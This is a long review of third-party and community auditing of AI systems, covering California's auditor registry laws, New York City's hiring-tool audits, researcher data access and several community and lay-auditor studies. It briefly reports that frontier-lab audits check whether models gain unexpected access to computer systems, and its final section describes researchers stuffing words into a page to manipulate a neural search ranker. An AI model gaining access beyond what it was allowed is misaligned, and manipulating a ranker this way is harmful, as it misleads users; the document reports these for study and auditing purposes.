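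An audit team must collectively have the knowledge and skills the job requires, and must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. AB 1405 doesn't require auditors to pass an examination or have a minimum amount of experience. Licensed accountants can meet its independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates any who break the law.

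The auditor gives the company a report, which must describe any faults, suggest remedies where appropriate, and state what the auditor could not examine. The last requirement would have exposed an omission like HireVue's, but only to readers of the report, and neither law requires the company to publish it. Verification organisations must report to the agency and the legislature each year on their methods and funding, but not on what they found in particular systems.

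### Affected people and community groups under the California laws

Neither law gives affected people a role in an audit. Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor, but this procedure doesn't cover complaints about the AI system itself. SB 813 directs the agency to consult "as appropriate" with any of several kinds of organisation, including consumer, labour and civil society groups. It also creates working groups to help identify standards. The only required members are engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts, though the agency may add others.

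According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier draft would have had a seven-member commission develop the standards, with one seat for civil society and another for someone representing workers' interests. Legislators removed the commission on 24 August 2026, two weeks before the bill reached the governor. The final law reserves no seats for affected people, though two seats would not have guaranteed them much influence.

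The independence rules could keep some affected people out. A warehouse worker probably has no "material responsibility" for the software that schedules his shifts, so the 12-month rule would not exclude him. But under the general rule, an auditor might decide that his current job impairs his objectivity, or that a rejected applicant's objectivity is impaired because she is suing the company.

Community groups also need to know whether they can still run audits without registering. AB 1405 defines a covered audit as one that assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems" necessary for an AI system's compliance with state law. Tenants who send test applications to a screening program and compare the answers are examining its outputs, not the landlord's internal controls. The bar on unregistered audits therefore doesn't appear to cover their tests, or most audits by journalists and academics.

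However, the law does not expressly exempt any of these groups, and it defines an audit by what is examined, whether or not anyone was required to commission it. If a hospital invited patients to assess the procedures it uses to comply with California's anti-discrimination law, they might be conducting a covered audit even though the hospital did so voluntarily. The patients might also be unable to register, because the law defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. They could work under a registered auditor, but that auditor would then sign the report and could control the method. The agency can issue regulations before 2029, and a short one could settle how the law applies to these groups.

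### Arguments for and against the California laws

Seven senators voted against SB 813 in January, but none voted against the final version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The state Assembly approved the bill by 67 votes to 6.

Supporters argued that the state needed rules for auditors before it could require audits. The committee's analysis for a hearing on 1 July 2026 lists several California bills that had included compulsory independent audits, and notes that none had become law with that requirement. Business groups had objected that AI auditing had no common standards and no way to hold bad auditors to account. A registry partly addresses this objection. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, also favoured a voluntary scheme in which the state chooses the public-interest goals and qualified experts check whether a system meets them.

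The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Workday, replied in a letter to SB 813's author that California was moving too early and should first decide which uses of AI need outside verification. It pointed out that the bill requires no minimum experience, recognised accreditation or independent validation of an organisation's methods, so an official title could lend credibility to weak auditors. It also feared that separate Californian rules would diverge from international standards, and preferred that companies assess the impact of their own systems.

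The Business Software Alliance's other main objection was that companies would feel pressed to buy audits to protect themselves in court, which would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. An early draft of SB 813 would have given companies a defence against some injury claims if an approved body had certified their product. Under the final law, a company's audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

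The criticism that qualifications are missing is persuasive, though the agency can still add some. The fear that companies will be pressured to buy audits is also plausible, but people who want more audits may see that pressure as a benefit of the law. It would be worse if companies bought the easiest audit available and showed it to a jury.

The registry may soon cover compulsory audits. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Newsom signed another law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots, which simulate friendship or romance, to undergo independent audits of their compliance with its child safety rules. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that running the registry under an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

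### New York City's experience with compulsory audits

New York City makes audits of some hiring and promotion tools compulsory but leaves companies in control of much of the process. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools must have an independent auditor test them for race and sex bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the same ratios as under the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum score.

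In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched for employers' audits and notices as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. The researchers do not conclude that the rest broke the law. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing has no such tool, has judged that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

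Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above four-fifths. This could mean that the tools were fair, but employers with worse results may have kept them private. Jacob Metcalf, one of the researchers, has said auditors told his team that some employers had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it because the numbers looked bad. These employers apparently feared a discrimination lawsuit more than the city's fines, which are up to $500 for a first violation.

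*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked under the law. The interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors. The researchers concluded that the law had not established an effective auditing regime. Their sample was small, but the problems they describe help explain what the students found.

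The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, three quarters failed to reach the right department.

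A California-style registry could have settled who was qualified to audit, but employers would still have decided whether the law covered them. Raji's oversight board and mandated access would address more of the failures, if someone other than the employer also decided which tools needed an audit.

### Outside auditors for the largest AI companies

According to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies that build the most advanced AI models (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They will also aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review its compliance by the end of January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that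 the promises are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies will hire these auditors, so the auditors will not be third parties in the strict sense. Reuters does not report any rules on who can serve as an auditor, what auditors may see or whether they will publish. The commitment covers model safety, particularly whether models gain access to computer systems in unexpected ways, but not whether they treat people fairly.

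Illinois has gone further. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the Illinois governor signed an act in July 2026 requiring major developers of frontier AI to have an annual independent audit. According to the California committee, the version the legislature passed gives auditors access to all the materials they reasonably need and gives the state's attorney general access to their reports. Developers must publish a high-level summary. The company still selects and pays the auditor, but it has less control over access and publication than under the California laws.

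### Access for outsiders

Uninvited auditors control their own questions and conclusions, but a company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. Many websites forbid fake profiles and automated data collection, which are among the most useful methods for auditors without company access. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who had asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy, and the researchers replied that the volunteers had agreed to take part.

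In the United States, the main criminal risk came from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that prosecutors could once read as covering breaches of a website's terms. Researchers challenged the law because they wanted to test job sites for discrimination using fictitious profiles. In 2020 a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that the act did not make breaking a site's terms a crime by itself, and the Supreme Court read the act narrowly in another case a year later. But a company can still sue for breach of contract, and even a weak lawsuit can be ruinous for a small community group.

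Research exemptions give limited help to people who audit AI systems for bias. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but its definition of that research concerns security flaws and doesn't clearly cover tests for discrimination. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research into the trustworthiness of AI. It reasoned that researchers were hindered mainly by companies' control of accounts and terms of use, which the exemption would not have changed.

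*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. It suggests that independent reviewers, such as universities, could help decide who qualifies, so that companies can't favour friendly researchers. These promises could also protect lay auditors if the reviewers accepted people without academic posts.

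Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Detailed rules took effect in October 2025. The research must help to identify or reduce systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights or to children. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken the platform's security, but it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides.

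Platforms must also give qualifying researchers, including those at non-profit bodies, access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access.

Testing from outside remains useful alongside these rights, because it doesn't rely on data that the platform selects. For example, *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) used three pairs of simulated TikTok accounts, one minor and one adult in each, to check whether TikTok followed a ban on advertising to minors based on their profiles. TikTok appeared to comply for the advertisements it sold itself, but commercial videos posted by influencers and brands, which the ban doesn't cover, were closely matched to the minors' interests. The study was small, with three pairs over ten days, and relied on software to label the videos, but the researchers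 didn't need TikTok's permission to do it.

The right to data doesn't cover most of the systems that assess people directly, such as a welfare agency's fraud model or an employer's hiring program, because it applies only to large platforms and search engines. It is also hard for affected people to use. A community group can't apply for internal data by itself, so it needs a partner at a research organisation, who has to keep the data confidential and may not be allowed to show it to the group.

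## Community audits of systems in use

A community group that can't get a company's internal data can collect its own. Its members can record how a system treats them, test it together in public, or work with researchers who simulate its users. Unlike workshop and laboratory studies of auditors, these audits examine systems that already affect people, and they can expose faults that developers never thought to look for. But the people who come forward rarely represent everyone affected, so it is often hard to tell how common a fault is.

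A group also has to know that a system exists before testing it. *An Action-Oriented AI Policy Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, an early aid for campaigners that helps with this. It contains a definition of AI for policy debates, a flowchart for checking whether a technology fits it, a worksheet for breaking a system into its parts, and questions to ask vendors, policymakers and public agencies. For example, a campaigner could take the questions to a council meeting about new police cameras. This takes little more than an evening and may reveal that officials bought a system without asking about its error rates. But the toolkit gives campaigners no way to test whether the answers are true.

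### How Eticas works with communities

The Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit organisation, has a method for community-led audits of AI systems. *Community-led AI Audits*, by Galdon-Clavell, Wu and Byrum, divides it into nine steps, six of which are for planning. The method builds on Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023), which explains how to examine a system without its developer's cooperation.

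An audit starts when a community brings a complaint to the auditors, or when the auditors hear of a problem and approach the community. Together they consider how many people the system affects, what harm it may do and whether they could get any access to it. They also list everyone involved, from the developers to affected people who never use the system.

Eticas relied heavily on interviews in its audit of RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend, because there was almost no public data on it. Iridia, an organisation that defends prisoners' rights, found people to interview, built trust with them and conducted the interviews. Prisoners knew the least about the tool, and prison staff said they didn't understand it or feel able to contradict its risk levels. The auditors couldn't have learned this from the program's code. But an advocacy group's contacts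 may be unusually critical of the prison system, so these interviews can't show how many staff felt the same way.

The auditors then work out which data they can legally obtain and choose a method that suits those data. Some methods need many community members, who can follow a script while using the system or donate records of their ordinary use. In the European Union, people can also demand a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, and a group can pool these copies. In other methods, such as simulating users or collecting web pages automatically, the community mostly advises and observes.

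Sometimes a community organisation has data that nobody else has. Eticas wanted to know whether ride-hailing apps offer worse prices or service in Roma neighbourhoods. Official records of Roma settlements in Spain are incomplete, so Fundación Secretariado Gitano, which has worked with Roma communities for years, supplied its own map.

During data collection, participants give written consent and the auditors remove identifying details. Community members help interpret the results, and the auditors explain the statistics to them. The final report is meant to support a campaign, a lawsuit or a request for a new policy. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues advise choosing the action before designing the audit. This is sensible, since a court may demand stronger evidence than a newspaper, but it also gives the auditors a reason to hope for a particular result.

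### Testing a face scanner on people with Down syndrome

One of these audits concerned Azul, a tool that Zurich Insurance Group used in Spain. Azul analyses a customer's face through a webcam to estimate their age, body mass index and smoking status, and calculates an estimated price for life insurance. Eticas' *Invisible No More* (2023) examines whether Azul works as well for people with Down syndrome as for others. Researchers had tested facial analysis for racial and gender bias, but had paid very little attention to this group.

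The auditors first interviewed four people, including a data engineer and a social psychologist. The auditors could not see Azul's code, but they could compare its age estimates with people's real ages. Cedown Jerez, an organisation that supports people with Down syndrome, recruited participants through its existing relationships. Eticas tested Azul on 20 people with Down syndrome and 20 without. Eticas also ran DeepFace, a freely available face-analysis program, on separate collections of photographs.

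| | With Down syndrome | Without Down syndrome |
|---|---|---|
| Azul, error rate for age | 7.19% | 4.45% |
| Azul, range of age errors | −14 to +21 years | −9 to +18 years |
| DeepFace, average age error | 10.6 years | 9.2 years |
| DeepFace, gender correct, everyone | 71.7% | 97.4% |
| DeepFace, gender correct, women | 43.3% | 80% |

The audit shows that Azul could badly misjudge a person's age. Azul estimated that a 23-year-old woman was 5 and a 21-year-old man was 33. The audit is weaker evidence that Azul was less accurate for people with Down syndrome, because both groups were small and had large errors. In a group of 20, one error of 18 years changes the average by 0.9 years. The main results also concern ages, not premiums. Insurers would normally charge more for people they thought were older, but Azul's estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the age errors alone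 can't show that people with Down syndrome would have paid more.

The DeepFace figures for gender look more dramatic, but the two collections of photographs were not well matched. The people without Down syndrome were celebrities, whose pictures may be unusually clear. Their collection also seems to have contained few women. If DeepFace misjudged 20 percent of the women but only 2.6 percent of everyone in it, women can't have made up more than 13 percent of the collection (0.026 ÷ 0.20). Since DeepFace did worse on women, having so few of them would have raised its overall score for the celebrities. Comparing only the women is fairer and still shows a large gap, with DeepFace correct for 43.3 percent of those with Down syndrome and 80 percent of those without.

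Facial analysis probably works less well for people with Down syndrome, and slides from Nexa (2024), a research centre in Turin, support this general finding. Two commercial programs identified gender correctly for 91 and 93 percent of people with Down syndrome, against 98 and 97 percent of a comparison group. But these programs made most of their mistakes on men with Down syndrome, labelling 15 out of 100 as women. So a buyer can't use an audit of one product to predict which errors another will make.

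The Azul audit may not be community-led in the strict sense. Galdon-Clavell and colleagues credit Cedown Jerez with recruiting participants and inviting them to donate data. This work is valuable, but it gives the community much less control than choosing the questions would. It also places a burden on the community, because participants handed over images of their faces and Eticas relied on trust that Cedown Jerez had spent years earning.

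An auditor told Computer Weekly that outsiders doing this kind of work can't reach every part of a system but can learn enough to "raise concerns and invite action", which is a fair description of what 40 volunteers can achieve.

Public records can sometimes supply the totals that volunteers can't. Eticas has also audited Serbia's Social Card registry, which combines official data to help decide who gets welfare payments. Separately, the A 11 Initiative, a Serbian rights group, sends the government a freedom of information request about the registry every year. Its *Social Card continues to push poor people out* reports that more than 60,000 people lost financial assistance in the first four years of the law behind the registry. This figure takes little work to collect and covers the whole country, but it doesn't show why people lost their payments. A paper published by the Council of Europe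 describes claimants who lost aid because the registry recorded income they had never received. The World Bank had supported the reform, and its management considered the alleged harm unrelated to the registry, according to the World Bank Inspection Panel's *Public Sector Efficiency and Green Recovery DPL*. Settling the disagreement would require checking a random sample of the lost claims.

### Users who test a system in public

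Audits can also begin without an organiser. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) give that name to cases where people notice a harmful fault during normal use of a system and then investigate it. Typically, the person who notices the fault tells others, they test explanations for it, and the company may then respond.

The tests of Twitter's image cropping followed this pattern. In September 2020 a user posted a screenshot of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise his Black colleague's face. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures to fit its preview, which showed only the user, who was White. He swapped the positions of the two faces and posted the picture again, and the preview still showed only him.

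Thousands of people joined in. One put photographs of the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and Twitter's algorithm chose McConnell whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that this was because McConnell's tie was red and Obama's was blue, so a user swapped the ties, and the algorithm still chose McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter said it had tested the algorithm for bias before using it, but its staff had not foreseen all the ways people would use it.

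Swapping the ties was a good experiment because it changed one thing and ruled out one explanation. Public tests like this can show that a fault occurs and that other people can reproduce it, but not how often it occurs, because people are more likely to post a striking result than a dull one. Suppose that a cropping program ignored race and picked a face at random. If 1,000 users each tried two arrangements of a White and a Black face, about 250 would see the White face chosen both times. Those users would have an apparent example of racism to post, and the other 750 might post nothing. The tests of Twitter inspired a later statistical analysis, which measured how the algorithm treated different racial and gender groups.

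*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) studied who does the work in such audits. The researchers collected 17,984 tweets about four cases and sorted them into five roles. The cases were Twitter's cropping; ImageNet Roulette, an art project that showed people the often offensive labels an image classifier gave their faces; Portrait AI, an app that redrew people of colour as White; and Apple Card, a credit card whose customers complained that women got lower credit limits than their husbands.

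| Role of the tweet | Twitter cropping | ImageNet Roulette | Portrait AI | Apple Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a cause or a test | 5.7% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Giving evidence | 9.7% | 52.4% | 72.5% | 3.7% |
| Spreading news and information | 4.7% | 30.6% | 17.6% | 85.1% |
| Adding social or technical context | 8.1% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Reacting emotionally | 69.2% | 13.3% | 8.1% | 0.3% |

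Between 86 and 94 percent of participants posted only once. In three of the cases, only one account was among both the ten that posted most and the ten that drew the most likes and retweets. So a few people did much of the testing, and a mostly different few brought it to wide attention. Li and colleagues argue that the single posts mattered because together they attracted journalists and officials.

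The table is approximate. The researchers labelled 1,800 tweets by hand, and the program they trained to label the rest was 88 percent accurate. Some of the "evidence" was also accidental, because many Portrait AI users shared their pictures without meaning to test anything.

Public attention is a poor guide to whether a complaint is right. In the Apple Card case, New York's financial regulator investigated and found no unlawful discrimination against women, though at least one critic called its methods inadequate. Shen and colleagues contrast complaints about two review sites. Business owners accused Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising, and the dispute led to hundreds of lawsuits, but nobody proved the accusation. Booking.com users got little publicity for correctly finding that a guest who gave a hotel the lowest mark on every question still produced a score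 of 2.5 out of 10.

The difference may come partly from the stakes, since the Yelp complainants feared for their livelihoods. But the Booking.com fault was also much easier to prove. Anyone could check it by filling in one form, whereas a fair test of Yelp would have required comparing many firms that advertised with similar firms that didn't.

Everyday auditing costs an organiser almost nothing, because users do the work unpaid. But users who start an audit can't be sure that anyone will join them. In January 2019 a user pointed out that Twitter's cropping had cut off the heads of two women but not those of two men, and very few people took it up. The method suits systems whose output people can see and share. It suits benefit decisions less well, because a rejected claimant can't easily repeat her claim with one detail changed and may not want to publish her finances.

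### Turning parents' worries into measurements

Researchers can test a community's suspicion more systematically. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) examines the fear of parents in Kyrgyzstan that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian to Kyrgyz. Russian was compulsory in schools when the country was part of the Soviet Union, and many people still see it as the language of success.

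The team had already spent about eight months with 15 families in the capital, Bishkek. Of the 74 videos they saw children watch, 70 were in Russian. This matched the parents' fears, but the team couldn't tell from it whether YouTube was promoting Russian or the children were choosing it. Parents also wanted to know what they could do. One family had blocked popular Russian video bloggers, and the children had switched to English.

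The researchers turned the worry into a number they could measure, the share of recommended videos in each language. They then wrote programs that posed as new YouTube users on computers in Kyrgyzstan, and had them do what the children did:

- Some opened the homepage and recorded the first six videos, 232 times in Bishkek and 232 times in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian.
- Others searched for 144 popular terms in their original form, in Russian and in Kyrgyz, and recorded the first ten results. Of these terms, 59 reflected children's interests and 85 adults'.
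- A third set watched ten children's or adults' videos in one language, then browsed for eight steps and recorded six recommendations at each.

The homepage results only partly supported the parents' fears. In Bishkek, the capital, new users got about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones. In Kochkor, they got slightly more Russian videos than Kyrgyz ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). Still, the mixture in Kochkor was much the same as in Bishkek, even though the village has hardly any Russian speakers.

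The searches gave stronger support. Even with equal numbers of searches in each language, children's terms produced more Russian results than adults' terms, with an odds ratio of 1.51. If 40 percent of the results for adults' terms were in Russian, this ratio would mean about 50 percent for children's terms. The odds ratio for Kyrgyz results was 0.12, which would reduce a share of 30 percent to about 5 percent. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as the names of Minecraft and Harry Potter, brought up far more Russian videos than Kyrgyz ones.

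The browsing results were less expected. Simulated children who had watched Russian cartoons and simulated adults who had watched Kyrgyz videos continued to get mostly videos in the same language. But simulated children who had watched Kyrgyz cartoons got fewer Kyrgyz videos as they browsed. By the eighth step they were getting more English videos, and more videos without words, than Kyrgyz ones. So YouTube did draw these simulated children away from Kyrgyz, but toward English as well as Russian.

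The researchers also tested remedies. When a simulated parent watched Kyrgyz videos before a simulated child used the same device, the child got more Kyrgyz recommendations at all eight steps, even after watching Russian cartoons. Searching in Kyrgyz also helped. Families can do both without waiting for YouTube to change anything.

This kind of audit can show that a system treats defined kinds of user differently under controlled conditions, and it doesn't depend on who chooses to complain. But the researchers couldn't see why YouTube recommended what it did. Two channels alone have over 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz children's videos, so these aren't scarce, but Russian ones may be more numerous or more popular. The simulated users also had short histories and no accounts, unlike a child who has watched for years. Escher and colleagues suggest that YouTube accelerates the shift to Russian, but the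 audit measured recommendations, not speech, and couldn't separate YouTube's influence from that of parents who speak mostly Russian at home.

Most of the cost was labour. Language software couldn't handle Kyrgyz speech, so students in Bishkek labelled 10,741 videos by hand. Two students judged each video, at 9 cents a judgement and about 120 judgements an hour. That comes to roughly 180 hours and $1,900, not counting the work of a third student who settled disagreements. The eight months with families, the programming and the analysis must have cost much more. An audit in English could have automated some of the labelling, so communities with less common languages pay more for the same evidence.

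The team tried to repeat the audit in Haiti, Algeria and Ukraine, but gives details only for Algeria. There they expected YouTube to favour French, the language of the former colonial power, but it most often recommended recitations from the Quran. The programs ran properly, but the researchers didn't know enough about local concerns to interpret the result, and a count of French videos may not have addressed those concerns. The software is therefore easier to reuse than the months of fieldwork needed to interpret its measurements.

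Nigatu and Raji (2024) also began with local experience, interviewing 15 Amharic speakers who described unintentionally coming across sexual videos that break YouTube's rules. The interviews identified this harm, and analysing 9,313 search results let the researchers look for it beyond those 15 people.

### Collecting conversations as people use a chatbot

A one-off audit can miss faults that appear after an update or only with long use. Collecting reports continuously avoids this by letting people report their experiences as they happen. MonitrLLM is a browser extension that collects such reports about chatbots. The user describes a conversation, says what she wanted from it and how it went, rates her satisfaction from 1 to 5, and adds a link to the full text. She can later view or delete her reports.

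*MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) tested a community audit for two weeks with 26 students who used ChatGPT. The students sent 206 reports, of which 194 had a usable conversation. They rated their satisfaction at 4.19 out of 5 on average, yet in about 23 percent of the conversations they had not achieved what they wanted. The researchers counted a failure only if the student's comments or rating pointed to one.

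The comments revealed problems that can't be seen in a transcript or a score. One student asked 16 follow-up questions and gave the conversation 4 out of 5, but noted that about a tenth of the information was wrong. Conversations with follow-up questions failed 30 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for single exchanges. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of interest might be counting people who are struggling. The follow-up questions may not cause the failures, since people ask more of them when a task is hard or the first answer is poor.

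These reports show that particular users had particular problems, and the transcripts let others check many of the details. They don't give the chatbot's overall failure rate, because students chose which conversations to report. If students reported half of their failures but only a tenth of their successes, the 45 failures and 149 successes in the sample would represent 90 failures and 1,490 successes, a failure rate of under 6 percent. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations from people who agree to it, which would solve this problem but would reduce their privacy. A random sample still wouldn't reveal errors that users fail to notice, such as a false claim that they believe.

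The University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA’s Facial Recognition Technology* (2025) describes a two-year study by the Algorithmic Justice League of face scans at American airports, based on accounts from hundreds of travellers. The study found that 99 percent of these travellers received no spoken notice of their right to refuse. This suggests that such notice was uncommon, but the figure may not hold for all passengers, because people who had a bad experience were probably more likely to send an account.

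MonitrLLM's pilot offered participants only entry into a draw for six $50 gift cards, but two researchers had to read and classify every conversation. A permanent version would also need somebody to run the server, protect the data and keep participants interested after the novelty wore off. The 194 usable reports came from only 25 students, so a few people's habits could have shaped the results. The pilot's two weeks were also too short to show whether the system can detect a change over time.

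The students also had little say in what counted as important. The researchers wrote the form and devised the categories of failure. They acknowledge that this falls short of their own idea of community-centred evaluation. Another group can change the questions, because the software is free to adapt. A disability organisation could ask whether an answer worked with a screen reader, but it would need a technical partner or a member who can program.

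## Tests of what lay auditors find and miss

Much of the argument for lay auditors rests on the claim that they find harms that experts miss. Shen and colleagues based their 2021 description of everyday auditing on 15 prominent cases in which users had investigated a suspected fault. Some of these cases, such as Twitter's cropping algorithm, show that experts missed something. But a collection of famous cases can't show how often users look for a fault and find nothing, or what a team of experts would have found in the same time. Later papers still cite the 2021 work to support the general claim.

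A test of the claim would require lay auditors and experts to examine the same system, and someone to check whether the extra findings were real. Most researchers have studied only lay auditors. Their studies can show what lay auditors do well and badly, but not whether experts would do better.

### Naming the groups a system could harm

In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested how well ordinary people can identify whom a government AI system might harm. They recruited applicants through Prolific, showed them a three-minute video about bias in AI, and excluded anyone who got either of two questions about it wrong. Those who passed saw a worked example in which a fictional social worker audits a hiring program. The social worker's answers appeared beside each question, and participants could open a note explaining the reasons for them.

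The main analysis covers 110 people. The researchers wrote 13 scenarios based on real uses of AI in the public sector, such as allocating housing, detecting immigration fraud and planning vaccine deliveries. They report ratings for 12 of these. Each person assessed up to three scenarios. For each one, they read a description of the system, rated how risky a mistake would be, and chose from a list the groups that the system might harm. The researchers had listed the groups they expected for each scenario.

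Precision and recall measure how well a participant's choices match such a list. Precision is the share of the chosen groups that are on the list, and recall is the share of the listed groups that the participant chose. In the housing scenario, the researchers expected four groups, defined by socioeconomic status, race or ethnicity, disability and parental status. A participant who chose race, disability and veterans would have a precision of 67 percent, because two of her three choices are on the list. Her recall would be 50 percent, because she found two of the four expected groups.

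In the study, 81.5 percent of participants named at least one expected group, and on average they matched 51.6 percent of the expected groups. The first figure is less impressive than it looks because one match is easy to get by luck. The paper mentions 12 groups by name. If those 12 made up the list, someone who ticked three at random in the housing scenario would match at least one expected group 75 percent of the time, but only 25 percent of the expected groups on average. The second figure, which measures recall, is therefore more informative. But recall also rises when people tick more boxes, since ticking six of the 12 at random would match half the expected groups on average. Jackson and colleagues don't give an overall figure for precision, which would show how far ticking more boxes explains the result.

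Participants noticed some groups much more often than others. Recall was at least 86 percent for national origin and for race or ethnicity, but only 43 percent for age and 29 percent for parental status. Recall for gender was 50 percent in the only scenario where the researchers expected participants to identify it, a system that looks for sex differences in the side effects of opioids. Some participants may have overlooked the obvious group, while others may have reasoned that a system designed to detect harm to women was unlikely to cause it.

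The benchmark is a bigger problem because it consists of the researchers' own judgements. Participants sometimes named veterans, married or unmarried people, or people of a particular sexual orientation or gender identity, none of whom the researchers had listed for any scenario. Jackson and colleagues count these answers as "false positives", though they acknowledge that the answers may reflect broad social awareness. But a participant who thought of homeless veterans in the housing scenario may have noticed something the researchers had missed. Because the benchmark scores every such addition as an error, it can measure how far lay people agree with experts, but it can't show that lay people notice groups the experts overlook.

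The risk ratings raise the same problem. The researchers coded the severity of each scenario from 1 to 5, and participants' ratings rose by 0.14 points for each step, or only about half a point on a five-point scale from the mildest scenario to the most severe. Participants gave one of the highest average ratings, 4.00, to a tool for evaluating teaching materials, although the researchers had coded it as the least severe. The participants may have misjudged the tool or worried about what a biased one would teach children.

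Gender, age, income, education and belonging to a minority did not predict how risky people thought a system was. Jackson and colleagues infer that public involvement should focus more on deliberation than on getting a demographic mix. Their data can't support so strong a conclusion. The model included only 107 people, and its estimate for minority status is imprecise. Members of minorities could have had anywhere from about 75% lower to about 25% higher odds than other people of giving a higher risk rating. The model also didn't test whether, for example, disabled participants were more likely to notice a risk to disabled people, which matters more to the case for recruiting them.

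The participants had no personal stake in the systems either, as the researchers acknowledge. Someone who assesses a housing algorithm on Prolific may never have applied for public housing. Eric may also have influenced the answers, because the introduction described his work on housing insecurity and barriers to employment. The study provides reasonable evidence that people with a few minutes' preparation can identify some of the groups at risk, but little about lived experience.

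### A manipulated result that people accepted

Jackson's participants worked from written descriptions, whereas Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, gave people a working search engine with a fault planted in it. They held three workshops on a university campus in Glasgow, with four, nine and eight people. Most of the 21 were students or young professionals, and each received £40 for a two-and-a-half-hour session.

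The search engine covered a copy of English Wikipedia and could rank results in two ways. BM25 matches the words in a query, while MonoT5, a neural network, reorders BM25's first 100 results by meaning. When participants searched for "famous doctor" with each, BM25 returned pages that happened to contain the words, and MonoT5 returned mostly biographies. On a standard 0-to-1 measure of whether the most relevant results come first, BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1.

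The participants were not satisfied with MonoT5's results, despite their perfect score. Some asked whether the doctors were all dead and all men, and noted that most were European. The standard measure did not capture these concerns, but an expert might well have noticed the same problems. Researchers had found similar imbalances in image searches years earlier. The participants also already knew what to look for, because the facilitators had shown them a search for "chemist" before these tasks whose results lacked gender and ethnic diversity.

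At the end of each workshop, participants discussed the wider effects of search engines. Rezk and colleagues sorted their concerns into four categories.

| Category | Examples of participants' concerns |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Misinformation, misplaced trust, the effort of judging whether a source is credible |
| Representation | Missing minority views, results that are too similar |
| Infrastructure | Unknown sources, no way to contest a ranking, openness to manipulation, a few powerful companies |
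| Society | Political polarisation, stereotypes, unfair advantages for content optimised with AI |

This list covers much more than a relevance score could. It also includes practical demands, such as a way to report harmful results and more information about where articles come from. One participant compared filtering the results to putting tape over a problem that had begun much earlier. But the list records people's worries, and nobody tested whether this search engine had polarised or misled anyone.

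In the last task, participants used MonoT5 to search for the painkiller Tylenol. The researchers had exploited a known weakness in the program by adding the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the title and summary of a biography of Helen Keaney. This moved the page from 17th place into the top five. The researchers displayed only five results to make the page easier to spot.

Participants at first accepted the ranking as genuine, even though they had come to audit the system. They became suspicious only after the facilitators repeatedly asked them to look more closely at individual results. One then noticed that the summary read strangely and mentioned Tylenol several times. Some said afterwards that they had expected AI to be wiser or harder to manipulate.

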